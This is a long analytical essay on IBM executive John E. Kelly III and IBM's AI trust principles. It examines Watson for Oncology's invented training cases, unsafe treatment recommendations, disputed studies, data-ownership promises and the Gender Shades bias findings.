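# John E. Kelly III on trustworthy AI and IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency

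## What Kelly and IBM meant by trust

John E. Kelly III is a retired American technology executive who ran IBM's research laboratories and then its Watson business, a family of AI products named after the computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In the second half of the 2010s, Kelly argued publicly that people would rely on AI only if they knew when a company was using it, how the company had trained it, why it gave a particular answer and who owned the data. IBM, under its chief executive Ginni Rometty, published similar principles in January 2017 and rewrote them the following year. Kelly, Rometty and IBM made many of the same promises, but Kelly promised the most about explaining AI's answers.

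Kelly joined IBM in 1980 with a new doctorate in materials engineering and worked for many years on semiconductors. According to IBM's official biography, *Dr. John E. Kelly III* (2017), he later spent seven years as director of IBM Research, with about 3,000 scientists and technical staff, before taking charge of the versions of Watson for health, finance, education and other industries. In *John Kelly III '76, physics*, a profile for his old college's magazine, he told Perry that he had backed the *Jeopardy!* machine since 2007. CRN's *John Kelly, 'Father' Of Watson Computer, Retires From IBM* reports that he still led the Watson Health unit when he left. He decided on 15 December 2020 to retire on 31 December, according to IBM's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator. By then he was an executive vice president and, by Perry's account, the company's second in command.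 He was not responsible for what IBM did from 2021 onwards, though the filing allowed for occasional consulting at $7,800 a day.

### Why IBM needed trust

IBM sold Watson to organisations, and it most wanted hospitals, banks and other firms that hold sensitive records. In an interview at the Techonomy 2017 conference, transcribed in Worth's *IBM's John Kelly on AI, Cognitive Computing & Security*, Kelly put the market at about two trillion dollars, twice the size of the traditional IT industry. He said internet search cannot reach some 80 percent of the world's data because that data sits on IBM's systems or its clients' systems, and the clients intend to keep it there. Some banks would not let financial data leave their mainframes even for analysis, so IBM put its fraud-detection software inside the mainframe databases. Such customers will not buy AI from a supplier they suspect of taking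 their data.

IBM's name for what it was selling was "cognitive computing", meaning systems that learn from data and advise people. It also spoke of "augmented intelligence", AI that extends human judgement and does not replace it. Kelly's own phrase at Techonomy was "decision support". His case for openness can be laid out in four steps, though he never set it out this way himself:

1. AI is most useful as an adviser to professionals, who still make the decision.
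2. Professionals act on advice only when they can rely on it.
3. They can rely on it only if the supplier is open about where it uses AI, how it trained the system and how the system reached its advice.
4. So openness is a duty, and it is also a commercial need.

Kelly supported the idea of AI as adviser with experience more than evidence. He said that people working with machines beat either alone in every study he had seen, but he named none. He also said that in every industry roughly a third of human decisions are good, a third are middling and a third are bad, and that a well-designed system would fix most of the middling and bad ones. He gave no data for this either.

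He was more concrete about what professionals want. The day before the interview he had spent four hours with oncologists at a leading cancer centre. They had no interest in a machine that talked. They wanted to know how Watson had arrived at its recommendation for a given patient, and to click through to the articles behind it. Kelly was describing customers he hoped to keep, but the account is believable, since a doctor who orders a treatment has to answer for it. (Watson for Oncology, the IBM product that recommended cancer treatments after training with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, later drew heavy criticism.)

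The step from reliance to openness is the weakest, because people rely on plenty of machines they cannot explain. Kelly's colleague Guruduth Banavar, then IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing, made this point in a September 2016 paper, *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*. Banavar compared AI to a cash machine and to the brakes of a car, which people trust because they have behaved as expected many times. On this view, a good record is enough to start with, although Banavar also wanted interpretable algorithms.

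Kelly could answer with a distinction he drew in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an essay he wrote for the Computing Research Association around 2015. He distinguished older, deterministic systems from cognitive ones, which are probabilistic and produce hypotheses and recommendations. A driver finds out within a second whether the brakes worked, but an oncologist may wait years to learn how a treatment turned out, and never learns how the alternative would have done. When feedback is that slow, people have to rely partly on reasons where they would otherwise rely on a track record. The argument that trust requires reasons is therefore fairly strong for cancer treatment and much weaker for fraud detection, where a bank soon discovers which alerts were false.

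Kelly based the duty to be open on a claim he made to the Techonomy audience, that everyone has a right to understand where companies use AI and how they trained it. He asserted this right without arguing for it. What doctors need before they act gives a supplier who wants them as customers a commercial reason to be open, but it doesn't show that anyone is owed openness. The right also covers more people than the commercial argument, because it includes patients, who buy nothing from IBM.

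### Being trusted and deserving trust

People trust a product when they rely on it, and it deserves their trust when it does what they rely on it to do. They can easily trust a product that doesn't work or distrust one that does. Patients trusted bloodletting for centuries, and a hospital may leave an accurate instrument unused because the maker refuses to say how it works.

Kelly's commercial argument is about the first of these, because it concerns what doctors and bankers need before they will act. It would hold equally well if openness merely reassured them. Much of what he and IBM said elsewhere has the same emphasis. In a statement for the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge he signed for IBM in 2020, Kelly wrote that society will trust AI more when people can see that it is developed according to ethical principles. Banavar was more careful. He wrote of the "right level of trust", which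 implies that people can trust AI too much, and he wanted every system tested before it was deployed.

Openness indirectly helps a supplier deserve trust. It lets outsiders check the product, and a supplier that expects them to check has a reason to build a better one. But this only works if somebody does the checking and the supplier discloses the right things. It is useful to know where AI is in use, how IBM trained it and what reasoning led to a recommendation, but this information doesn't show how often the recommendation is correct.

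This came up at Techonomy itself, after Kelly called IBM "a trusted source of technology" near the end. The next questioner, the cardiologist Eric Topol, pointed out that IBM had bought full-page advertisements for Watson and that Kelly had appeared in a *60 Minutes* segment about its results at a North Carolina cancer centre, but that no peer-reviewed paper had yet come out to back the claims. He asked whether Kelly could be more transparent about that. As Worth records, Kelly replied that the North Carolina paper would appear within 30 or 60 days and that 37 papers were in peer review. That was the right kind of answer, since published results bear on whether Watson deserved trust.

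Kelly's handling of criticism earlier in the conversation was worse. He said that doctors who said Watson had taught them nothing new belonged to the third who always get it right, and that some of the weakest third might find it threatening. If he attributes indifference to a doctor's skill and hostility to insecurity, it is hard to see what a doctor could report that would count against the product.

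After leaving IBM, Kelly put more weight on evidence. In QMENTA's *AI in Neurological Clinical Trials*, an undated interview, he said that researchers and regulators need confidence that AI systems are "scientifically valid and explainable", and he called for rigorous validation. QMENTA sells AI software for clinical trials, and Kelly sits on its board of advisors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *John E. Kelly III*. He was therefore again speaking for a supplier, but a system's validity doesn't depend on how its users feel about it.

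### The principles of 17 January 2017

IBM published its first set of three principles on its THINK blog as *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. A repost, SwissCognitive's *IBM own principles for Cognitive Computing* (2017), preserves the date, 17 January 2017. Rometty presented the principles the same day on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

IBM's principle of **purpose** stated that its AI exists to augment human intelligence, and that the processes and products in which it embeds AI "will and should remain within human control". Rometty said more bluntly at Davos that people can always "pull the plug", according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty lays out guidelines for ethical AI development* (2017).

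Under **transparency**, IBM committed to disclosing when and for what purposes its products use AI, the major sources of data and expertise behind them, and the methods used to train them. It also said that clients own their business models and intellectual property, and promised to work with them to protect their data and insights.

Under **skills**, IBM promised to help students, workers and citizens learn to use cognitive systems and do the new jobs those systems would create.

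IBM mentioned neither explainability nor bias. It used "transparency" to mean disclosure about a system as a whole, whereas explainability means being able to say why the system gave a particular output. A hospital could have the full list of journals and teaching hospitals behind an AI cancer adviser and still not know why it recommended one drug over another for a particular patient.

IBM had already thought about both subjects. Four months earlier, Banavar had written that AI systems should be able to explain why they recommended a particular output, and that bias can enter through the training data or the algorithm. IBM never said why the January principles left them out. Rometty partly addressed the omission in an interview at Davos on 18 January. Kuo (2017), in *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty*, reported her saying that people "don't want a black box" and that Watson shows its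 level of confidence and the sources behind a diagnosis. She also said that IBM would not repurpose one company's data to help a competitor.

### Kelly's four promises

Later in 2017, at Techonomy, Kelly told his interviewer that IBM had come out with a policy on data and AI. He may have had in mind the language of "data responsibility" that IBM (2017) was using by October, with the slogan "your data, your insights". He summarised the policy as four promises:

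1. A client's data, and the insights Watson draws from them, remain the client's.
2. IBM tells clients when it is using AI.
3. IBM tells them how and where it trained the AI.
4. IBM shows how Watson reached a decision.

Rometty had said most of this at Davos, but Kelly was firmer about the last item. When an audience member, Jane Long, asked whether transparency might just mean dumping data on people who could not understand it, he answered that IBM would never put forward a cancer recommendation without being able to explain it, or offering to, "to that patient or that customer". The explanation would cover where Watson had trained, the references, the supporting evidence and, for anyone who asked, the machine learning. Including the patient was a large commitment, because a patient is a data subject, the person the data describes, and usually has no contract with IBM.

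The promises also limit one another. Kelly told Long that he could not show everything behind a recommendation, because that would mean sharing one client's data with another. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that a doctor using Watson could look at previous patients. Both can be true only if the hospital that treated those patients agreed to share their cases or if the cases no longer identify anyone, and Kelly did not say which.

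Kelly had become less strict about the use of client data by the time of another undated interview, with QMENTA. He praised the way the company's "aggregated, anonymized data" from many customers would support its own AI development and give it a lead that rivals could not close. In 2017 he had assured clients that IBM was not building a grand model to use against their competitors. QMENTA never made that promise and so did not break it, but Kelly was now recommending a strategy close to the one he had said IBM was not pursuing.

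### The 2018 rewrite

The later text, "Principles for Trust and Transparency", is on an undated web page, but it dates from 2018. IBM (2024) states that it introduced the principles that year. VentureBeat's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty calls on developers to embrace responsible AI principles* (2018) reports that Rometty set out all three at the Viva Technology conference in Paris on 24 May, so their substance was public by then. Two documents could suggest 2017 instead. IBM named the principles in its corporate responsibility report for 2017, but companies normally finish a report on a year after the year is over. The slides in IBM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set out the principles above footers that read October 2017, but other footers in the same slides read 2018, so the older ones are probably left over from a previous presentation.

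Rometty had already been making the case for such principles. The World Economic Forum's *We need a new era of data responsibility*, published in January 2018, called for clarity about who owns data and the insights it generates. CIO Australia's *Unexplainable algos?* attributes the same words to her, along with the view that companies should withdraw algorithms they cannot explain.

In the new version, IBM kept augmentation as its first principle, merged skills into it, and added some lobbying positions, such as opposition to taxes on automation. Data ownership, which had been half a bullet point in 2017, became a separate principle. Under it, clients own their data and the insights from them, and IBM uses client data only with agreement and for stated purposes. The heading is "Data and insights belong to their creator", but IBM makes these commitments to clients, and disputes over personal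 data tend to start when the client and the data subject are different people.

The third principle is that new technology must be transparent and explainable. This is the biggest change from January 2017, and its wording is softer than Kelly's. IBM wrote that AI must be explainable if it is to help make important decisions, but its specific commitment is only "firm support" for policies that ensure people understand how a system reached its conclusion, which is weaker than promising a patient an explanation. IBM also admitted that nobody can fully eliminate bias and committed to keep testing for it. It has since updated the page to mention watsonx, its current AI platform, and has left these commitments in place.

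### Consciousness and agency

IBM later dropped a passage from January 2017 which said that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". IBM had said this position rested on science, but cited none. The pairing of consciousness with agency goes back at least to Kelly's essay of around 2015, where he wrote of cognitive computing that "none of this involves either sentience or autonomy on the part of machines" and immediately went on to call it augmented intelligence. It is unknown whether he contributed to the 2017 wording. Both sentences present AI as a tool that leaves people in charge, but Kelly was describing the systems of his day and IBM was making a prediction. Banavar, writing between the two, was more cautious than IBM. He treated self-aware, autonomous AI as a very distant goal that science barely understood, but he did not rule it out.

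The 2017 prediction about independent agency has held up poorly. In 2026 IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others sell AI agents, which are programs that take a goal, work out the steps and carry them out through other software, often for hours without anyone approving each step. If independent agency means acting without step-by-step direction, these systems have it. One could reply that IBM meant systems with purposes of their own, and that a person still gives an agent its task. On that reading the prediction holds, but it provides little of the reassurance it was meant to give about how far people would stay in control.

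None of this bears on consciousness, because a program can book flights and rewrite code whether or not it has any experience, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it does. IBM joined two separate claims with an "or", and if one is wrong, that isn't evidence against the other.

Agents are a problem for Kelly's argument because it starts from AI as an adviser. His oncologists could read Watson's reasons before deciding, but someone who hands a task to an agent often sees the reasons, if at all, only after the agent has acted. IBM dropped its sentence and the line about human control in 2018, well before it had agents to sell.

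## Explainability and the case of Watson for Oncology

Kelly made his strongest claim about explainability at Techonomy in 2017, when he said that Watson for Oncology was "not a black box" and that "any physician can click through the entire decision tree" behind a recommendation, according to Worth's transcript. A black box is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. A decision tree, by contrast, is a series of questions, such as whether the cancer has spread or whether the patient has kidney disease. Each answer leads to another question until the last one leads to a treatment. A doctor who disagrees with the result can trace it back through the tree to the exact question where the disagreement begins.

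Kelly added that IBM would offer the same transparency "across the board" with its AI. Doctors who used Watson for Oncology described a much less transparent product.

### One patient and four kinds of explanation

A supplier that promises to explain a recommendation could mean any of these:

1. It shows the doctor published studies that support the treatment.
2. It discloses who trained the system, and on what.
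3. It says why the system ranked this treatment above the others for this patient.
4. It publishes evidence that the system's advice is good.

Only the third is explainability in the strict sense. The fourth can make up for a missing explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, told the medical news outlet STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had. STAT published his account in a September 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

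The supporting study on Kang's screen showed that the taxane worked in patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, unlike the patient in this case. According to the reporters, the recommendation came entirely from what doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught the system, and the software then searched for papers to go with it. If so, the papers were not the reason for the advice, and Kang could not have learned the reason by reading them.

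He could also learn the name of the training source, and so whose habits he was looking at. But he couldn't tell from the name whether the New York specialists really gave taxanes to patients like his, or how many of them had been asked.

Kang got no explanation of the third kind. Memorial Sloan Kettering may have used taxanes more freely than he did, some other feature of the tumour may have outweighed the lymph nodes, or the recommendation may have been a mistake. Either of the first two reasons might have changed his mind, and a mistake should have made him ignore the advice, but he could not tell which it was.

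Kang could reasonably have deferred to Watson without an explanation if a trial had shown that patients did better when their doctors followed it, but there was no such trial. In September 2017, the only studies of the product were conference abstracts, and all but one were written by paying customers, co-written by IBM staff, or both.

Kelly could fairly claim the first kind of explanation and part of the second, and these had some value. Sujal Shah, an oncologist at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, said the articles gave him more confidence in a chemotherapy his team had already chosen. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, junior doctors used the survival rates on the screen to challenge their seniors. Kelly may have thought of this as the decision tree, since his own examples of an explanation at Techonomy were mostly references, supporting evidence and the name of the training hospital.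 But that isn't what "decision tree" means, and an oncologist in the audience would have expected more than Kang had.

### The invented patients

Kelly also said at Techonomy that Watson had trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering for five years on all of the hospital's data, and that IBM was "totally transparent" about how it was trained. The following July, STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Its reporters had seen parts of two slide decks from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer. Norden wrote that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", and he largely blamed Watson's training.

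Watson was trained on a small number of "synthetic" cases, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had made up. As of July 2017, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without consulting a statistician. One or two doctors supplied the correct answers for each type of cancer, so the training reflected what a few specialists would prescribe and included nothing about how real patients had fared.

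Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it had started with historical cases in 2014, and that IBM then found invented ones more suitable because old records reflect old standards of care. That is a reasonable defence of using invented cases, but it doesn't excuse misdescribing the method. In February 2017 IBM's website still referred to "thousands of historical cases". About two months before the STAT report, Kelly was still telling an IBM audience that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data, including past patients and their outcomes. In April 2018 he had called it critical that everyone involved know what data the system had trained on, a standard IBM was not meeting.

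Norden's most alarming example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab, a drug that doctors shouldn't give to anyone who is bleeding seriously. The drug's label carries the strongest type of American safety warning because it can cause fatal haemorrhage. STAT found no mention of harm to any patient in the documents, and nobody has reported any. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from system testing. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, said without qualification that it did, in a blog post quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*.

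Testing is meant to catch errors like this, but the example also shows why doctors want the third kind of explanation. It would let a doctor see at once whether the software had taken the bleeding into account. Otherwise, the doctor has to know enough to spot the error, and the hospitals that stood to gain the most from Watson had the least expertise. UB Songdo Hospital, in the capital of Mongolia, employed no cancer specialists, and Scientific American reports that its doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100 percent of the time.

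The slides predate Kelly's Techonomy claim by a few months. IBM staff had shared them widely among Watson Health's managers, who worked in Kelly's part of the company. There is no evidence that he had seen them, and he may have repeated in good faith what colleagues told him, but his account of the training was still badly incomplete.

### New York's preferences

Even training on real patients would have taught Watson its trainers' opinions. In 2017 STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers train it on bladder cancer. The group had to mark each treatment green for recommended, orange for an alternative or red for not recommended. They soon reached patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, a situation with little research. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, but they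 continued. Users later got a more confident account of what green meant. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, which tested the 2019 version at a Chinese lung cancer centre, describes it as meaning a "strong base of evidence".

Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that a doctor who sees few cases of a rare cancer should be able to draw on it. That is a good argument if the doctor knows whose experience it is. But the head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter was telling patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

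For many recommendations, the honest explanation may have been short, something like "a specialist in New York would do this, and the evidence is thin." Doctors could have used that, but it would have been harder to sell.

Doctors outside the United States complained that Watson's advice was too American. Oncologists at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33 percent of cases and dropped the project. Leif Jensen, a centre director at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, said Watson gave too much weight to American studies. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

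In the most careful test of this complaint, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues in Amsterdam invented 190 patients who had just had surgery for colon cancer (*The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, 2018). They varied the features that should affect the choice of chemotherapy and compared Watson's advice with the Dutch and American guidelines. In 69 cases (36 percent), Watson recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline ruled out, and in another 96 it suggested such chemotherapy for consideration. It never recommended or suggested chemotherapy that the American guideline ruled out.

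This result is good evidence that Watson's advice followed American practice. It doesn't show that Watson was wrong about a third of Dutch patients, because the researchers chose their cases to cover every path through the guideline, common or not, and didn't judge which was right when Watson and the guideline disagreed. The result also counts a little in IBM's favour. Norden had complained that Memorial Sloan Kettering's advice departed from the American guidelines, but on this one narrow question Watson never recommended anything those guidelines excluded.

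Keikes and colleagues also used Oncoguide, a free program that really is a decision tree and lays out the Dutch guideline question by question. It ignores the patient's age, but doctors know this and adjust for it. They could not tell whether Watson took age into account, or whether it would still do so after the next update, which directly contradicts Kelly's claim.

IBM told STAT in reply that it had kept improving the product, with 11 software releases in a year and new national guidelines for several cancers. It said that Watson for Oncology covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used it. IBM had also said that hospitals could customise it for local practice. These points address the complaint about quality and partly the one about American bias, but they would not have helped Kang understand why Watson suggested a taxane.

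### The North Carolina study

If Watson did not explain its recommendations, trust in them had to rest on evidence, so Eric Topol's question at Techonomy about the missing peer-reviewed papers mattered. Kelly promised that a paper from the University of North Carolina's cancer centre was coming and described its results. He said that in a retrospective study of 1,000 people, Watson had agreed with the doctors 98 or 99 percent of the time, and that in 30 percent of cases it had found something new that the doctors accepted they should have considered.

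The paper, *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, came out on 20 November 2017, as promised. In it, Patel, Michelini and colleagues tested Watson for Genomics, which takes a list of the mutations in a tumour and looks for drugs or clinical trials that target them. Kelly had spent much of the interview on a different product, Watson for Oncology, which was trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering. He called both products "Watson", so a listener could easily have taken the study as evidence for Watson for Oncology.

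Kelly's numbers were about right. The researchers took 1,018 patients whose mutations a panel of hospital experts had reviewed between 2011 and 2015, and ran the same data through Watson in November 2015. Watson identified every mutation the panel had called actionable, which is slightly better than Kelly reported. "Actionable" means roughly that an approved or experimental drug might target the mutation. Watson found additional actionable mutations in 323 patients, or 32 percent.

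Watson's new findings meant less for patients than Kelly implied. All the accepted ones came from seven genes that weren't on the hospital's list. For nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the finding depended on a clinical trial that had opened within the month before the Watson run, so the panel could hardly have considered it in its first review. By the time of the comparison, 98 of the 323 had died, 145 had no sign of disease and 33 had left the study or lost touch. The finding could have changed treatment for the remaining 47, under 5 percent of all the patients in the study. As far as the researchers knew, no patient entered a trial because of what Watson had found.

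Patel and colleagues are open about all of this, and 12 of the 25 worked for IBM. They argue for the product mainly on the basis of speed. A list of relevant genes is never finished, and software that takes three minutes per patient can keep up with new trials better than a committee can. This argument is persuasive, but it is not evidence that patients lived longer.

Watson for Genomics comes closer to Kelly's decision tree than Watson for Oncology does. It works through fixed steps, checking whether a mutation is harmful, whether a drug can target it, and whether that drug is approved or on trial. It also grades the evidence for each match, from a drug approved for that cancer down to biological evidence alone. A doctor who doubted a result could check it step by step.

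Kelly had also promised Topol many more papers, and plenty of research followed. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which the system's agreement with teams of doctors ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 percent. But agreement is a poor measure of whether advice is good, because advice that matches the doctors' own adds nothing new, and the studies don't show which was right when the two differed. Norden had warned colleagues in June 2017 that IBM's agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that a rigorous study, with the product already on sale, could be "embarrassing at best".

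### Kelly against the Wall Street Journal

On 11 August 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* published *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma*, and Kelly answered the same day with a blog post, "Setting the Record Straight". He wrote that the story and others like it "distort and ignore facts". Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* reprints much of the post. Miliard quotes more of it in *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* and notes that the *Journal* had interviewed Kelly.

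The *Journal* reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or cut back their Watson cancer projects. Kelly replied that IBM's three cancer tools were in use at 230 hospitals and health organisations, and that the number of patients they had reached had nearly doubled in six months, to 84,000. Both accounts could be true, since a product can lose some customers while it gains others. The figure of 230 is puzzling, however, because IBM had just given STAT the same number for Watson for Oncology alone.

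The *Journal* also reported that Watson had had "limited impact on patients" and that no published research showed it improved their outcomes. Kelly objected to the suggestion of "no patient benefit", a stronger charge that is easier to rebut. Citing peer-reviewed research and doctors' feedback, he said the answer to whether Watson helped oncologists make better decisions was a "resounding 'yes'". His examples were an 80 percent rise in enrolment in breast cancer trials at the Mayo Clinic, nearly 3,000 veterans whose care Watson had supported, and the North Carolina study, which he now attributed to the right product. The rise in enrolment may well be a real benefit, but none of the three examples is a health outcome, and all of them come from IBM's other two cancer tools. They are a fair reply to the *Journal*, which had criticised Watson's cancer products in general, but they are not evidence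 that Watson for Oncology helped doctors or patients.

On accuracy, the *Journal* wrote that Watson struggled with rare and recurring cancers because it lacked data, and that treatments were changing faster than its trainers could update it. Kelly pointed out that Memorial Sloan Kettering had helped train Watson on 13 cancers, which make up as much as 80 percent of cases worldwide. His reply covered common cancers but did not address the criticisms about rare and recurring ones or slow updates.

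He also asked for patience, saying that "grand challenges" do not happen overnight. In January 2022, after he had retired, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### IBM's transparency score today

IBM now builds foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other companies adapt for their own products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which rates companies on how much they disclose about such models, gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The average among the 13 companies was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Kelly had left IBM five years earlier, so the score is weak evidence about him.

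The researchers award one point for each of 100 items that a company discloses well enough. Thirty-four items cover what went into the model, such as data sources, computing power and the pay of the people who produced training data. Thirty cover the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company polices that use. IBM, scored on its Granite 3.3 model, disclosed six things that no other company did. It also prepared its own report for the researchers, which tends to raise a company's score.

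One finding in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) supports Kelly's old argument that business customers want openness. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were far more open than the rest, and they earned about five times as many points for transparency about what went into their models.

Wan and colleagues ask companies where they got any new human-written training data and what instructions the writers had. If IBM had publicly answered those questions about Watson for Oncology in 2017, its customers would have known about the invented patients a year before STAT reported on them. Several other items cover whether a company publishes its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Publishing that detail is a step towards the fourth kind of explanation.

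The index has very little on the third kind. Nearly all its items describe a model as a whole, so the facts they cover are the same for every answer the model gives. If a bank uses Granite to help screen loan applications, IBM's list of data sources can't explain why one applicant is turned down and the next gets the loan, because the list is identical for both. The closest item is whether users can see the intermediate text that a model writes on its way to an answer. That text concerns a single case, although it may not be what produced the answer. Nobody publishes a comparable score for explainability, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track it over time doesn't exist.

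## Data ownership and bias

IBM promised clients that they would keep their data and the insights its AI drew from it, and that IBM would not use one client's data to help a rival. The principles IBM published in 2018 include only the first promise. Rometty made the second at Davos, and Kelly made it at Techonomy. Under the published principles, IBM may still use a client's data for other customers if the client agrees. Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed to something similar when it trained a product for IBM to sell to other hospitals.

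In November 2017, Rometty told a Salesforce conference "Your data is yours, not mine to give away" and added that clients own the algorithms too, according to Channel Futures' *IBM's Rometty* (2017). This went further than the written principles, which mention only clients' business models and intellectual property, so it is unclear who owns a model built by IBM and improved with a client's data.

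The promise suited IBM because its clients paid it fees. A bank that buys fraud detection doesn't want its records to improve a competitor's system. Facebook gives its service away and earns money by using what it learns about people to sell advertising, so it could hardly have promised the same. At Techonomy, the interviewer suggested that Kelly give the leaders of Facebook, Google and maybe Amazon a little tutorial. "Yeah, next question," Kelly replied, as Worth records. IBM also gave up less than the comparison with Facebook suggests, since by Kelly's account its clients would never have handed over their data on looser terms.

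IBM had one large consumer business, the Weather Channel app, which it had owned since 2016. In January 2019 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the IBM subsidiary that ran the app. He alleged that it asked users for their location to provide local forecasts, then shared that data with advertisers and other companies without properly telling them. IBM said it had always been open about how it used location data. The subsidiary settled in August 2020 and agreed to explain the practice more clearly. The app's users were not clients as IBM's principles use the term, so the promise about data ownership did not cover them.

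### The hospital and its patients

If a hospital stores diabetic patients' records on IBM's cloud and uses IBM's AI to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month, the hospital owns both the records and the predictions under IBM's promise. IBM can still train a new product on the records without breaking that promise if the hospital signs an agreement allowing it. The promise doesn't give patients ownership of the records or predictions, or require anyone to ask their permission.

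IBM promises to obey privacy law wherever it operates, encrypt data, restrict access, and remove identifying details where the permissions require it. This protects patients against thieves and careless staff, but it gives them no say in what the hospital and IBM agree to. They also have no say when a government demands records. If the government orders IBM to keep the demand secret, IBM says it will challenge the order so that it can tell the client, but it makes no such promise about telling the patient.

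Kelly's use of "your" blurred the difference between IBM's clients and individuals. He told the Techonomy audience that "your data is your data", and later that most of "your health records" sit on IBM's systems. The first "your" meant IBM's clients, whom he also called "the owners of the data". The second meant the people in the room, who don't own their health records under IBM's scheme. He had offered patients an explanation of Watson's advice, but never ownership of their data. The essay that the World Economic Forum published in January 2018 implied that people do own their data, because it called on companies to be clear with customers, and governments with citizens, when asking them to give up that ownership. IBM's principles of that year contain nothing similar.

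IBM had a reasonable excuse, since it has no dealings with the patients and the hospital is much better placed to ask them. Ownership may also be the wrong right to give a patient. A hospital record contains the doctors' own notes and judgements, and a patient who owned hers outright could sell it and lose control of it for good. Most patients would probably do better with a right to hear about new uses and refuse them. If so, IBM should not have called its principle "Data and insights belong to their creator". It is hard to say whether a medical record is created by the patient who has the illness or the doctor who writes it down, and in practice IBM treats whoever signed the contract as the creator.

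### Kelly on bad data

Kelly said that AI machines are "as dumb as a rock until you give them data". Unlike an ordinary program, which follows written instructions, Watson learned from examples, so a fault in the examples could become a fault in its advice. Kelly warned that if you feed the system the wrong information, "you're just going to propagate bad stuff", whether in healthcare or in finance.

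Kelly also worried about sabotage. A hacker has to change an ordinary program to corrupt it, but slight changes to a learning system's training data may be enough to make it do things its owners never intended. Kelly therefore wanted companies to protect the data as well as the algorithms, and to know where the data came from.

Bias and sabotage need different remedies, though Kelly discussed both as if they were about keeping data clean. A company that discovers tampering can go back to an earlier copy of its data, but biased data usually has no better earlier copy. If a hospital has treated few Black patients, a system trained on its records can serve Black patients badly even if the records are accurate. Guarding the records won't fix this, so someone has to notice which patients are underrepresented and collect data about more of them.

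### Gender Shades

In February 2018, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that one of IBM's own products had this problem. The paper tested whether software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell from a photograph if someone was a man or a woman. IBM's software was part of its Watson Visual Recognition service.

Most people in existing collections of test photographs were light-skinned (86 percent in one collection), so a program could score well on them and still fail on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They ran the test in April and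 May 2017.

IBM's software was right 87.9 percent of the time overall, but its error rate was 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men, 7.1 percent for lighter-skinned women, 12.0 percent for darker-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Random guessing would have an error rate of 50 percent. The other two companies, Microsoft and Face++, also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8 percent and 34.5 percent.

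The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members' skin types varied most. IBM's software still got 33.1 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong and none of the lighter-skinned women, although the lighter-skinned group had fewer than 30 women. The test covered only the labelling of people as male or female, so it doesn't show how often IBM's software would mistake one woman for another, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests.

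IBM replied that it had spent nine months on a more accurate version of its software with different training data, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of Watson, said the new training set had half a million images, balanced by type. He said the new model was not specifically a response to the paper, though IBM had taken up the questions it raised. IBM's reply also said that large companies trust it to look after their most valuable data. That was beside the point, because protecting clients' data does not stop the software from misclassifying women as men.

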